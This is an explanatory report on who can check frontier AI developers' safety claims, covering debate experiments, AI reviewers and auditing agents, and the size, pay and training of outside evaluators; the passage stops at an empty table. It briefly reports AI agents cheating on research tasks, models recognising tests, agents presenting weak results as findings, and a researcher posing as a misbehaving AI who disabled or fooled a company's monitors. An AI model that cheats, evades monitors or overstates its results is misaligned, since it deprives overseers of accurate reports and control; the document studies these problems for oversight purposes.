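In October 2026 Carro and colleagues published a test with 507 people recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most people, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again. Others dealt with a single consultant that had to defend an assigned statement. The researchers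 balanced the groups so that about half the people in each began with a correct general belief about the subject.

| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with answers combined by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate in the top row is statistically significant, but less impressive than it looks because that group started below chance. If everyone in it had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, the group's score would have risen to 50% on average, and that rise is more than half of the improvement. The percentages are consistent with 92 people giving 38 correct answers before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 heads in 92 tosses would not be surprising. The consultancy group began at about 50%,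 so guessing would not have raised its score on average.

Better evidence comes from a larger pool of participants, which includes people who read a debate before discussing it in a group. After reading, participants in this pool were right 61.3% of the time, which is hard to attribute to chance. Combining their answers by a vote seems to improve accuracy further. Discussion did not improve it, as the people who met in groups were right 63.0% of the time before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. Participants who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were also more accurate, at 75%, but they supplied only 27.6% of the judgements.

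The experiment gives reasonable evidence that debate can move laypeople towards the truth. Its participants were wrong in nearly four cases out of ten, and an auditor with that error rate would be of little use. However, they were members of the public with a few hundred words to read, while an auditor has weeks and can look things up. How much debate would help a trained auditor with a hard technical question is still unknown.

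Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI does not work reliably. When Carro and colleagues tried this, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. Accuracy also fell for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of copies of a single model, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, while panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

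A more demanding test compares special protocols with open consultation, an ordinary conversation in which a capable model is free to give its own best answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies that made this comparison, and people who used the protocols did no better overall than people who simply consulted the model. Its authors knew of no published test with a modern frontier model and human judges in which any such protocol had beaten open consultation. The study by Carro and colleagues isn't such a test, because its consultant had to argue for an assigned side.

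The right comparison depends on why someone is checking. A person who wants an answer, and has a model that is usually honest and right, may as well ask it. An auditor needs the most help when a model might be misleading people, and a study with a truthful adviser can't show whether debate would help in that case.

Debate may also become less useful as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games, including one about finding hidden backdoors in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the stronger system, but the success rate in every game fell as that gap grew.

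### AI reviewers and the people who use them

Scientific peer review has become a large, informal test of AI-written critiques. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. Of the points raised by AI reviewers but by no human reviewer, 81.8% were correct. Someone who reads an AI review therefore gets many valid criticisms they would otherwise have missed, but also has to recognise some false ones.

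AI reviewers also tend to repeat each other. Two of them made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. In the sabotage study described above, combining several people's reports helped because they had noticed different things. Combining reports from many copies of one model would probably help much less, which weakens the hope that anyone could benefit from cheaply running dozens of AI auditors.

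The AAAI-26 conference gave AI reviews to its reviewers and authors as an experiment, then surveyed them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, and 49.4% thought the AI reviews missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

### Researchers grade an AI's answer to their own question

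In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had unusually well-qualified people check an AI agent's work. The team took two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. They gave the agent each paper's central question, then asked researchers who had written that paper to grade the agent's answer. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives have changed.

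The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate funds for experiments. They completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help except with one fault in the software that ran them. This surprised most of the colleagues Kirgis and his co-authors had asked for predictions. But the research was poor, and the papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents had tried their more ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, given up on them within about ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result.

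Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on changing data, objected that the agent had tested a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. He called this a "proof by example". An AI reviewer had made nearly the same objection, and the AI reviews also included many of the graders' other criticisms. But they listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The human experts mainly contributed by judging which faults mattered.

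The study is only modest evidence that checking requires experts of this calibre, because nobody with less expertise graded the papers. Both papers were bad enough that a competent outsider might have rejected them too. The graders also knew that an AI had done the work, had their own favoured approach to the question, and were co-authors of the study. The AI reviews were nearly all unfavourable, but both papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the AI reviewers could have recognised a good one.

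Human experts are not very consistent reviewers either. Kirgis and colleagues describe two trials in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again.

Reviewers may also be losing a shortcut. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that they have long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought and a polished paper as a sign of months of effort. AI can now produce polished prose on demand, so he wants reviewers to disregard the writing. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did not yet write well, and both graders complained that the prose was almost impenetrable. But if agents' prose improves before their judgement does, reviewers without deep knowledge of the subject will have fewer signs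 of quality to rely on.

### More work than anyone can read

Expertise doesn't help much if experts have no time to review the work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts them.

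The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Many of the remaining reviews were approvals with no comment. The share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

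These reviewers were the company's own engineers, so they lacked time and attention more than knowledge. It is unclear whether quality suffered. Developers did not undo changes more often, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI. Auditors could still ask frontier developers how much of their code review is done by people, because a policy that every change must pass review could remain formally in force while the human part of that review steadily shrinks.

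Methods for helping weaker judges have so far had little practical effect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier company using scalable-oversight protocols in production. It also reports no known research on extending human oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research.

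### AI agents as auditors and safety researchers

An AI agent can carry out some of an audit. A person tells it which behaviour to look for, such as deceiving a user. The agent invents a situation in which the model under test might behave that way, plays the other characters, and adjusts its approach over several turns of conversation. Another AI reads the transcript and scores it. Petri, an open-source tool, automates such audits, so an auditor can run far more of them than a team of people could by hand.

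These agents have some of the weaknesses of inexperienced auditors. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, they left tools unused and missed clues. If an agent finds no problems, that may only mean that it was weak at eliciting them or that the model recognised the test.

Companies have begun using agents to fix faults in models as well as find them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents shared their findings and worked for up to 48 hours. Their best methods reduced all ten faults. Most of the improvements held up in Petri audits, and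 they carried over to larger models.

For comparison, 28 human researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human idea scored above zero once the evaluator had disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not affect how well they did.

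Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, whose model did the work, but the three authors write that they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". The human researchers had one attempt, which they could not revise after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of the agents' lead is luck. The authors add that the 28 may not represent the strongest researchers in the field. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about who would do better on equal terms, and stronger evidence that agents can search through many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 that the researchers received.

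The agents could do this because people had already done a difficult part of the work by choosing the ten faults, collecting three to five tests for each, and checking that the tests were sound. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods did not generalise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has no target when a fault is new or so rare that nobody has written a test for it. Such faults would often be an auditor's most valuable discoveries.

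In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the retrained version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Petri was both the training target and the measure of success. An outside auditor would want to repeat the measurement with a different tool, since training can teach a model to do well on one particular test.

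### Checking the tools

Tools like these could plausibly let more people do the checking, but someone still has to decide whether to believe the output. Three people could not have done the Hugging Face investigation without an AI to read the transcripts. A regulator with a few technical staff could use an agent to try thousands of conversations with a new model, or to suggest the next question for a developer.

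People struggle to check work beyond their expertise when AI makes mistakes they can't see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even honest AI agents, which don't try to sabotage the research, could produce a safety case with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Much safety research has no agreed test for a right answer, so a mistaken result can look as convincing as a correct one. A company that missed such an error would go ahead believing its model was safe, whereas it would know if it had failed to find a solution.

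Using a second AI to check the first only partly answers this. AI monitors examined all 1,601 attempts by Chen and colleagues' agents and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). None of those 39 produced a method that the paper reports as its best. But the figure includes only cheating that the monitors caught, and the monitor that confirmed each case was the same model as the agents, so they are likely to share any blind spots.

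A person can test an auditing tool without redoing all its work. They can plant known faults in some models and count how many the tool finds, read a random sample of the transcripts it has passed, or repeat part of the audit with a tool built on another company's model. This takes far fewer hours than a full audit by hand but more expertise per hour, because the person has to know what a realistic fault looks like and recognise one that the tool has missed. The tools are therefore likely to increase the number of people who can carry out an audit that someone else has designed well, but they do much less to increase the number who can design one.

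If a tool finds 45 of 50 planted faults, its true success rate on faults of that kind is probably between about 78% and 97%. A regulator without much technical knowledge could reasonably take that result into account. However, the test doesn't measure how well the tool finds kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

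## How many capable checkers work outside the companies?

Perhaps a few hundred people work for specialist evaluators outside the companies. Several thousand academics also have some of the skills an audit needs, but most of them study other things.

Leaving out government institutes and the large accounting and consulting firms, the number of technical staff at outside evaluators who could carry out part of a safety audit is probably in the low hundreds. This is a rough estimate based on about a dozen better-known groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire, Redwood Research, SecureBio, Gray Swan, Haize Labs, FAR.AI, Apart Research, Vals AI and Epoch AI. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Formosa Deportiva's copy of a CNBC article from October, puts METR at fewer than 50 full-time staff. If all twelve groups were that large, they would employ fewer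 than 600 people, including administrators. Some are probably much smaller, and not all of them do audits. Epoch AI mainly collects data, and Vals AI mostly measures how well models do tasks in particular industries.

Adding up staff lists can also count the same person twice, because researchers move between outside groups. These moves don't increase the total number of checkers. METR names 25 technical staff besides its leadership. They include Ryan Greenblatt, who was at Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote Epoch AI's study of job advertisements earlier in 2026.

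### Two decades of AI researchers leaving universities

Universities are the obvious place to look for more checkers, but they have long been losing ground to other employers. The best data on this come from *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a March 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. It has not yet been peer-reviewed.

Four economists, Ufuk Akcigit, Craig Chikis, Emin Dinlersoz and Nathan Goldschlag, followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. Using a large catalogue of academic papers, they counted people as AI researchers if they had published more in AI or a related subject than in any other field. They then looked for each author in the Census Bureau's employment records, which cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs. Because names alone are unreliable, they searched for people with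 the right name within 50 miles of the author's institution, then checked whether the institution had employed one of them within two years of the paper. They matched 63% of paper-author pairs this way. The method's main advantage is that people stay in the data after they stop publishing.

The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" means any employer outside higher education, so a professor who left Berkeley for METR or a hospital would count as having moved to industry. The share working for AI developers was therefore lower than 68%. The data end before ChatGPT's release and the hiring that followed.

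The absolute numbers are less discouraging. The economists counted about 7,500 AI researchers in industry in 2001–2010 and 18,000 in 2011–2021. If academics made up about a third of the total in the later period, as they did in 2019, there were roughly 8,500 of them. But the economists defined AI research broadly, including computer vision and mathematical optimisation. An excellent scientist who has spent a career on medical images or delivery routes may not know how to get a language model to show its full ability.

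### What a move to industry pays

The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. The best-paid 1% of academics earned $301,000 in 2001 and $392,000 in 2021. The gap therefore grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million a year. The true gap is probably larger, because the earnings records leave out unexercised share options.

Most AI researchers earn much less than that. Between 2011 and 2021, men doing AI research averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. Average academic pay fell by 22% after inflation between 2001 and 2021. The economists think this is partly because the sample came to include more doctoral students and part-time teachers, whose recorded pay is low.

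As the pay gap widened, the share of academics moving to industry each year rose from about 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% by the early 2020s. Among researchers under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. The timing fits with pay drawing them out, but companies also had far more computing power and data by then, and the study doesn't separate the effects of pay, computing power and data.

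After 2017, young researchers increasingly moved to large, established firms, which the economists define as having at least 1,000 employees and being at least 20 years old. Moves to other firms stayed flat. Part of this shift may be due to the definition, since Google, founded in 1998, only met the age requirement in 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic are still too young to count as established, so the result provides little evidence about the companies that most need auditing today.

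### Fewer papers, more patents

To find out how moving to industry affects a researcher's output, the economists compared academics who went to industry with academics who moved to another university. This is fairer than comparing them with people who stayed put, because both groups had shown some willingness to leave. The two groups were also alike in age, field and year of moving. The study covers moves from 2004 to 2018 and follows each person for three years before and after the move.

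Relative to the comparison group, those who went to industry earned 63% more and wrote 65% fewer papers a year. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points. They also obtained 530% more patents, or just over six times as many, but this increase was from a low base, because their chance of getting any patent in a year rose by only six percentage points.

Patents don't replace papers for outside checkers, because companies patent inventions they want to protect, and a patent will rarely describe how a model failed a safety test. When a researcher stops publishing, people outside the company lose a potential colleague and most of what they would have learned from that researcher.

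The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. These figures don't include consulting contracts. A head count of professors would therefore overstate how many are fully outside the companies, although not all of the second jobs are with AI developers.

### Where new PhDs go

More recent data are somewhat encouraging for universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics, reports the first jobs of people who complete an AI doctorate in the United States or Canada. In 2024, 62.75% went to industry, 31.59% to academia and 1.96% to government. The rest were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation.

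| First job | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 9 |
| Total in the three sectors | 362 | 442 |
| Industry's share of that total | 77% | 65% |

Earlier reports put industry's share in 2022 at roughly 70%, compared with the 77% in the table, probably because they divided by a larger total. The 280 people who went to industry are 77% of the 362 with jobs in the three sectors, but they would be 70% of a class of 400 that included graduates in other situations. Industry's share fell from about 70% to 63% of the whole class, and from 77% to 65% of those with jobs in the three sectors.

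Academia took 66 of the 80 extra graduates, industry eight and government six. Stanford HAI wrongly says in its own summary that all the growth went to academia. It also says that the share going to industry stayed flat, which must be a slip, since it was the number that stayed roughly flat.

The AI Index doesn't explain why academic jobs grew. Industry hired about the same number of new PhDs in 2022, 2023 and 2024 (280, 278 and 288), so as graduating classes grew, most of the additional graduates had to find work elsewhere. Universities also had many more students to teach, as the number of master's graduates in AI software subjects in the United States rose by 82% between 2022 and 2024. Academics who had failed to get the company job they preferred would presumably leave sooner than those who wanted a university career, but the figures don't show how many of the new academics were in each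 group.

The increase challenges the idea of a brain drain, as Stanford HAI suggests, but only for first jobs, because the large companies also recruit people who have been in academia for years. If 6.6% of the 145 new academics moved to industry each year, the rate for young researchers in 2021, about 42 would leave within five years. The true loss could be higher or lower, since some people come back and company hiring has changed a great deal since 2021.

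A doctorate in AI doesn't necessarily teach someone to audit, either. If a tenth of the 2024 graduates had specialised in testing language models (a guess, and perhaps too high), universities, companies, evaluators and government offices in two countries would be competing for 46 people.

### Money is arriving faster than people

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. That October, the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, raised about $38 million for a joint project by METR and the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. This is far more than the earlier sums, but it is not an annual budget, since donors may pay such commitments over several years.

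Hiring has been harder. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, told Business Insider that the organisation was short of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. At the time, METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. The new commitments could pay fifty people that maximum salary, about $25 million a year in total, for nearly three years, leaving aside benefits and other costs.

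METR tells applicants that its base salaries are competitive with those of the top AI companies. That may well be true, but a company can also offer shares that could be worth far more than the salary, and a non-profit has none to give. In 2021, the best-paid 1% in industry were already earning almost four times METR's advertised maximum, before adjusting for inflation. People at that level who join METR are presumably giving up a lot of money, so pay alone can't explain where people choose to work. Some want to work on safety or to be free to publish.

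METR has still managed to recruit. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits strong interest from candidates and mentions new researchers from leading doctoral programmes. The report is an update for supporters, so it dwells on successes. It is also compatible with what Barnes said, because an organisation can attract many applicants but few who can do the work.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, took the opposite view, telling CNBC that the problem "as always, is money". He was talking about the whole field, and METR's finances are unusual. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs, describes grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for tests of whether models manipulate people. The Apart Research grant wouldn't cover six months' pay for one METR researcher at the top of the scale. Groups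 of this size can be short of both money and talent, especially when better-funded evaluators are hiring the same people.

Other parts of the field are growing quickly. Vals AI, a commercial company, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, compared with $8.5 million in April 2025. Neither organisation's growth adds directly to the number of people checking developers' safety claims, but staff at both get practice in measuring what models can do, so they could probably learn the rest of an evaluator's job faster than newcomers.

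### Governments draw on the same people

Adding government capacity to non-profit capacity would count some of the same work twice. Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund METR. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, pays METR for technical help with assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. FAR.AI is developing tests of manipulation for a group working with the same office.

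Founders Pledge claims that the AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its own safety standards on manipulation. As a charity raising money to fill this gap, Founders Pledge has a reason to describe it as large, but the office's use of outside contractors is consistent with the claim. Contracting is often a sensible way for a public body to get rare skills quickly, but it may leave the office with too few employees who can tell whether a contractor has done the job well.

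The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a very small supply of new AI PhDs to recruit from. Only nine of 2024's new AI PhDs took government jobs in the United States or Canada, and there is no reason to think most of them test frontier models. Most American federal jobs are open only to citizens, and 55% of those who completed doctorates in AI software subjects in the United States that year were not US residents. Non-profits and companies can choose from a much larger group because they can sponsor foreign graduates' visas. Stanford HAI expects tighter visa policy to reduce the number of foreign graduates in the coming years, which would shrink the supply for those employers too.

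Shared tools can help a little. METR has released Hawk, its software for running very large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it. A small public team that doesn't have to build this software can spend its time deciding what to test.

### Compared with the companies

The developers don't publish how many people they have working on safety. A columnist asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to estimate it from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news reports. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* puts the estimate at 373 people across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

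OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, but none gave an alternative figure. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI. Anthropic may be right, since people with a title like "member of technical staff" are hard to classify from outside. Glass.ai tried to allow for this by searching broadly, but the search also picked up people on temporary safety fellowships and some who had only taken part in programmes that pay for reports of software bugs, so the count has errors in both directions.

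If 373 is close to correct, these four companies together have about as many safety staff as the specialist evaluators have staff of any kind. But the companies' safety staff work beside thousands of colleagues who build the models and can answer their questions, while the outside evaluators have to study several companies' models at once. The companies can also expand much faster. OpenAI alone was advertising about 50 research jobs in March 2026, twice the number of technical staff listed on METR's website.

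### How far a small staff can stretch

Outside evaluators seem to have become busy, judging by METR's recent work. Between mid-August and early November 2026, METR published the Hugging Face investigation, both checks of Anthropic's acceleration, and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Updates* also lists a three-week exercise in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

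One or two people with the right access can evidently achieve a lot. In a similar exercise earlier in the year, a single METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Monitors could read the equivalent for the most advanced models, which had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks.

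Embedded evaluation takes much more staff time than a short exercise. Six METR employees have internal access at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research is placing six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers. That is 24 person-months on one group of questions at one company.

OpenAI signed up four firms at the same time, including METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR carries out two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own tests, and Goodfire studies the internals of models during training. If each of the four firms sent a team of six, OpenAI would need 24 outside assessors. Doing the same for Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI at the same time would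 bring the total to 120.

In theory, a field with a few hundred people could just about supply the auditors needed. In practice, many of its technical staff specialise in something else, such as biology or breaking safeguards, and the evaluators would have to drop most of their other research. Nobody would be left to audit Chinese developers or respond to an emergency like the Hugging Face breach. The present supply is therefore probably enough for a few deep assessments at a time, but well short of what continuous audits of every frontier developer would require.

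Large professional firms might close part of the gap. Anthropic is bringing in employees of Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture, to test its safeguards and whether its models behave in line with human values. Accenture can move people between projects and recruit on a scale that no non-profit can match, but it can't easily shorten the years of practice needed to become good at elicitation.

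### Ways into the work

METR's hiring shows two routes into evaluation. Some of its new researchers came straight from doctoral programmes, and it gave permanent jobs to some of the contractors who had built its software. The contractors already knew how METR runs its tests, so hiring them was much less risky than hiring strangers.

Fellowships are a shorter route than a doctorate. In MATS, one of the best-known programmes in AI safety, newcomers spend a few months on a research project with an experienced mentor. AI companies run fellowships too, and Apart Research has organised a six-month task force that tests models for manipulation. Participants learn by doing a small piece of real research, which suits a field with few textbooks.

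Fellows who learn to test models well become attractive to developers as well as evaluators, and some mentors work for developers. The number of fellows who finish a programme is therefore a poor measure of how many outside checkers it produces. A funder who wants more outside checkers would want to know where fellows are working three or four years later, whether those who took company jobs returned to outside work, and how many would have entered the field anyway. A programme that mostly admits people who already have offers from AI companies adds little to the supply of checkers, however good its teaching.

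The number of experienced supervisors also limits how fast a group can grow. If each senior evaluator can train two newcomers at a time, a group with ten senior people can take on 20, and those ten will do less auditing while training them. New funding can cover the newcomers' salaries within weeks, but they still need time to become senior. This may be why METR could raise $71 million in half a year and still have fewer than 50 staff.

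### Drain or training ground?

When a good researcher leaves a university or an evaluator for a frontier developer, people outside the company lose a teacher and someone who could have checked the company's claims. The study of 42,000 researchers raises this concern because universities contribute to accountability through peer review, replication and independent evaluation. About 70% of the researchers who moved to industry had not left it within five years.

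The opposite view is that companies train people who may later leave and check their work. Beth Barnes is the best example. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on scaling laws, then helped OpenAI set safety targets and evaluated scalable oversight methods there. When she founded METR in 2022, she knew how developers think about their own models, which she could hardly have learned elsewhere. If she had spent those years at a university, METR might not exist, or might be worse at its job.

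One founder's example shows only that this can happen. The study of 42,000 researchers doesn't show how often it does, because it would count a researcher who went from a university to Google and then to METR among the 70% who stayed in industry.

Several things discourage people from leaving AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares, so those who leave early to become assessors may still own part of a company they assess. They also warn about assessors who hope for a job at a company they are assessing. Knowledge of how to train a frontier model goes out of date quickly, so someone who waits four years for the shares and then takes a long break may have less to offer than an outsider would expect.

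Employees can also help outside checkers without leaving their companies, by explaining how things work and what to ask for, but they may be taking a risk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Fear of that kind would make each outside evaluator less effective, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

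For now, outside evaluators seem to lose more to the companies than they gain from them, mainly because the companies pay so much more. But the outside field is small enough that a modest number of people moving the other way could change this. If one in ten of the 373 safety staff in Glass.ai's estimate left each year to work for evaluators, the evaluators would gain about 37 people a year, more than all the technical staff METR names. A company with thousands of employees could replace its share of those people fairly easily, but the evaluators would struggle to replace 37 people hired away by the companies.

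## Does it matter which disciplines the checkers come from?

If outside evaluators gained 37 people a year from the companies' safety teams, most of the newcomers would presumably be machine-learning researchers and engineers. Whether that would be enough depends partly on whether people with similar training tend to look for similar problems. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Researchers from different disciplines do prefer different methods, but most of the relevant statistics compare people by employer or funding source rather than by what they studied.

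### How training could steer an audit

A discipline gives people questions to ask, methods for answering them and a standard of proof. A machine-learning researcher typically asks what a model can do, runs it on thousands of tasks, and trusts a result that others can reproduce with the same code. A clinician asks what is happening to a particular patient and will take one well-documented case seriously. A survey researcher asks how common something is and distrusts self-selected samples.

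Auditors can miss a harm even if they think it is important. A test that finishes overnight can't detect a harm that appears only after weeks of use. Because the harm has no score, an audit report built from scores leaves it out, and readers may take its absence as good news.

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) identifies six main approaches to evaluating AI, which have often developed in isolation and use conflicting terms. In interviews reported in *Organization Matters* (2025), red teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, described their work mainly as a security task in which they stood in for malicious hackers. Research on users tended to get low priority. A tester who plays the attacker may miss harms to people who simply trust the system.

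But their job was to play the attacker, whatever they had studied, and instructions alone can change what a tester finds. In simulations that used the same AI tester throughout, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that the properties of the tester's instructions predicted how often it succeeded (*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*).

### What 93 researchers said about studying people

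*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) looks most closely at disciplines. It reports a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, with follow-up interviews of 17, about "human research", meaning any study that collects data directly from people, such as an interview, a survey or an experiment. Of the 17 interviewees, six did technical work, five sociotechnical (which includes psychology and the study of how people use computers), four governance and two philosophy or ethics. Fourteen were in universities, half of them as students. Two worked for non-profits and one in industry.

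The interviewees broadly agreed that the field needs more evidence about how AI affects people. Some of the sharpest criticism of technical methods came from technical researchers. One complained that colleagues invent a scale from 0 to 100 and then treat it as the measure of goodness. Another said the hard part was defining a bad output, and that their own work had assumed someone else had done this.

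They had doubts about human research too. Some thought existing trials were poorly controlled or couldn't answer their research questions. Developers also update models faster than researchers can recruit participants. One technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence, such as interviews, was easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher thought researchers could learn a lot from ten people if they asked the right questions.

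Survey participants considered four risks: programmers losing their skills, languages dying out, biased decisions by AI, and human extinction. Researchers from different disciplines did not clearly differ in how serious they thought the risks were, although governance researchers thought them more imminent. Training had more effect on the methods they favoured. For a serious harm that is already happening, which appears to be the baseline case, sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points more useful than other methods on a five-point scale. Technical researchers also preferred methods involving people, but by 0.42 points. For a serious future harm, such as extinction, the estimated preferences were 0.41 and 0.09 points respectively. The timing of the harm therefore mattered about as much as the researchers' training.

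This counts against the simplest version of the claim, that training determines what people worry about. But Bo and colleagues chose the four risks, and someone who recognises a risk on a list might not think of it when designing a test.

Respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier to doing human research (2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4), followed by lack of funding (2.3) and lack of access to participants (1.8). These ratings didn't differ clearly between disciplines, but technical researchers rated not knowing how to do such studies as a bigger barrier (1.9) than sociotechnical researchers did (0.87). In interviews, one researcher put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had lost the grant for a study of people that would have cost $300,000.

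Several junior researchers also had supervisors who opposed or did not value such work, and one feared that her colleagues who work on theory would dismiss it as "woman" research. Another barrier is that non-profits and companies often have no ethics board to approve studies of people. Most specialist evaluators are non-profits, so they might be unable to run a trial even if they hired a psychologist.

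The survey's main limit is that it measured opinions about methods and did not test how many problems respondents could find in a model. Bo and colleagues also recruited mainly from one interdisciplinary conference, so researchers with no interest in other fields probably stayed away, and the true divide may be wider. Only seven of the 93 respondents worked in industry. The discipline labels are blurry because 77 identified with more than one research area. Bo and colleagues have all done human research themselves, so they might favour it.

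### Discipline, employer or funding?

Four larger studies bear on who chooses the problems, though none sorts people by discipline. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared safety papers from five AI companies with those from six American universities. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored how much detail developers and third parties gave about seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) looked at the range of topics in papers with and without an author from industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) sorted papers by the funders their authors thanked.

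| Study | Sample | What it compares | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
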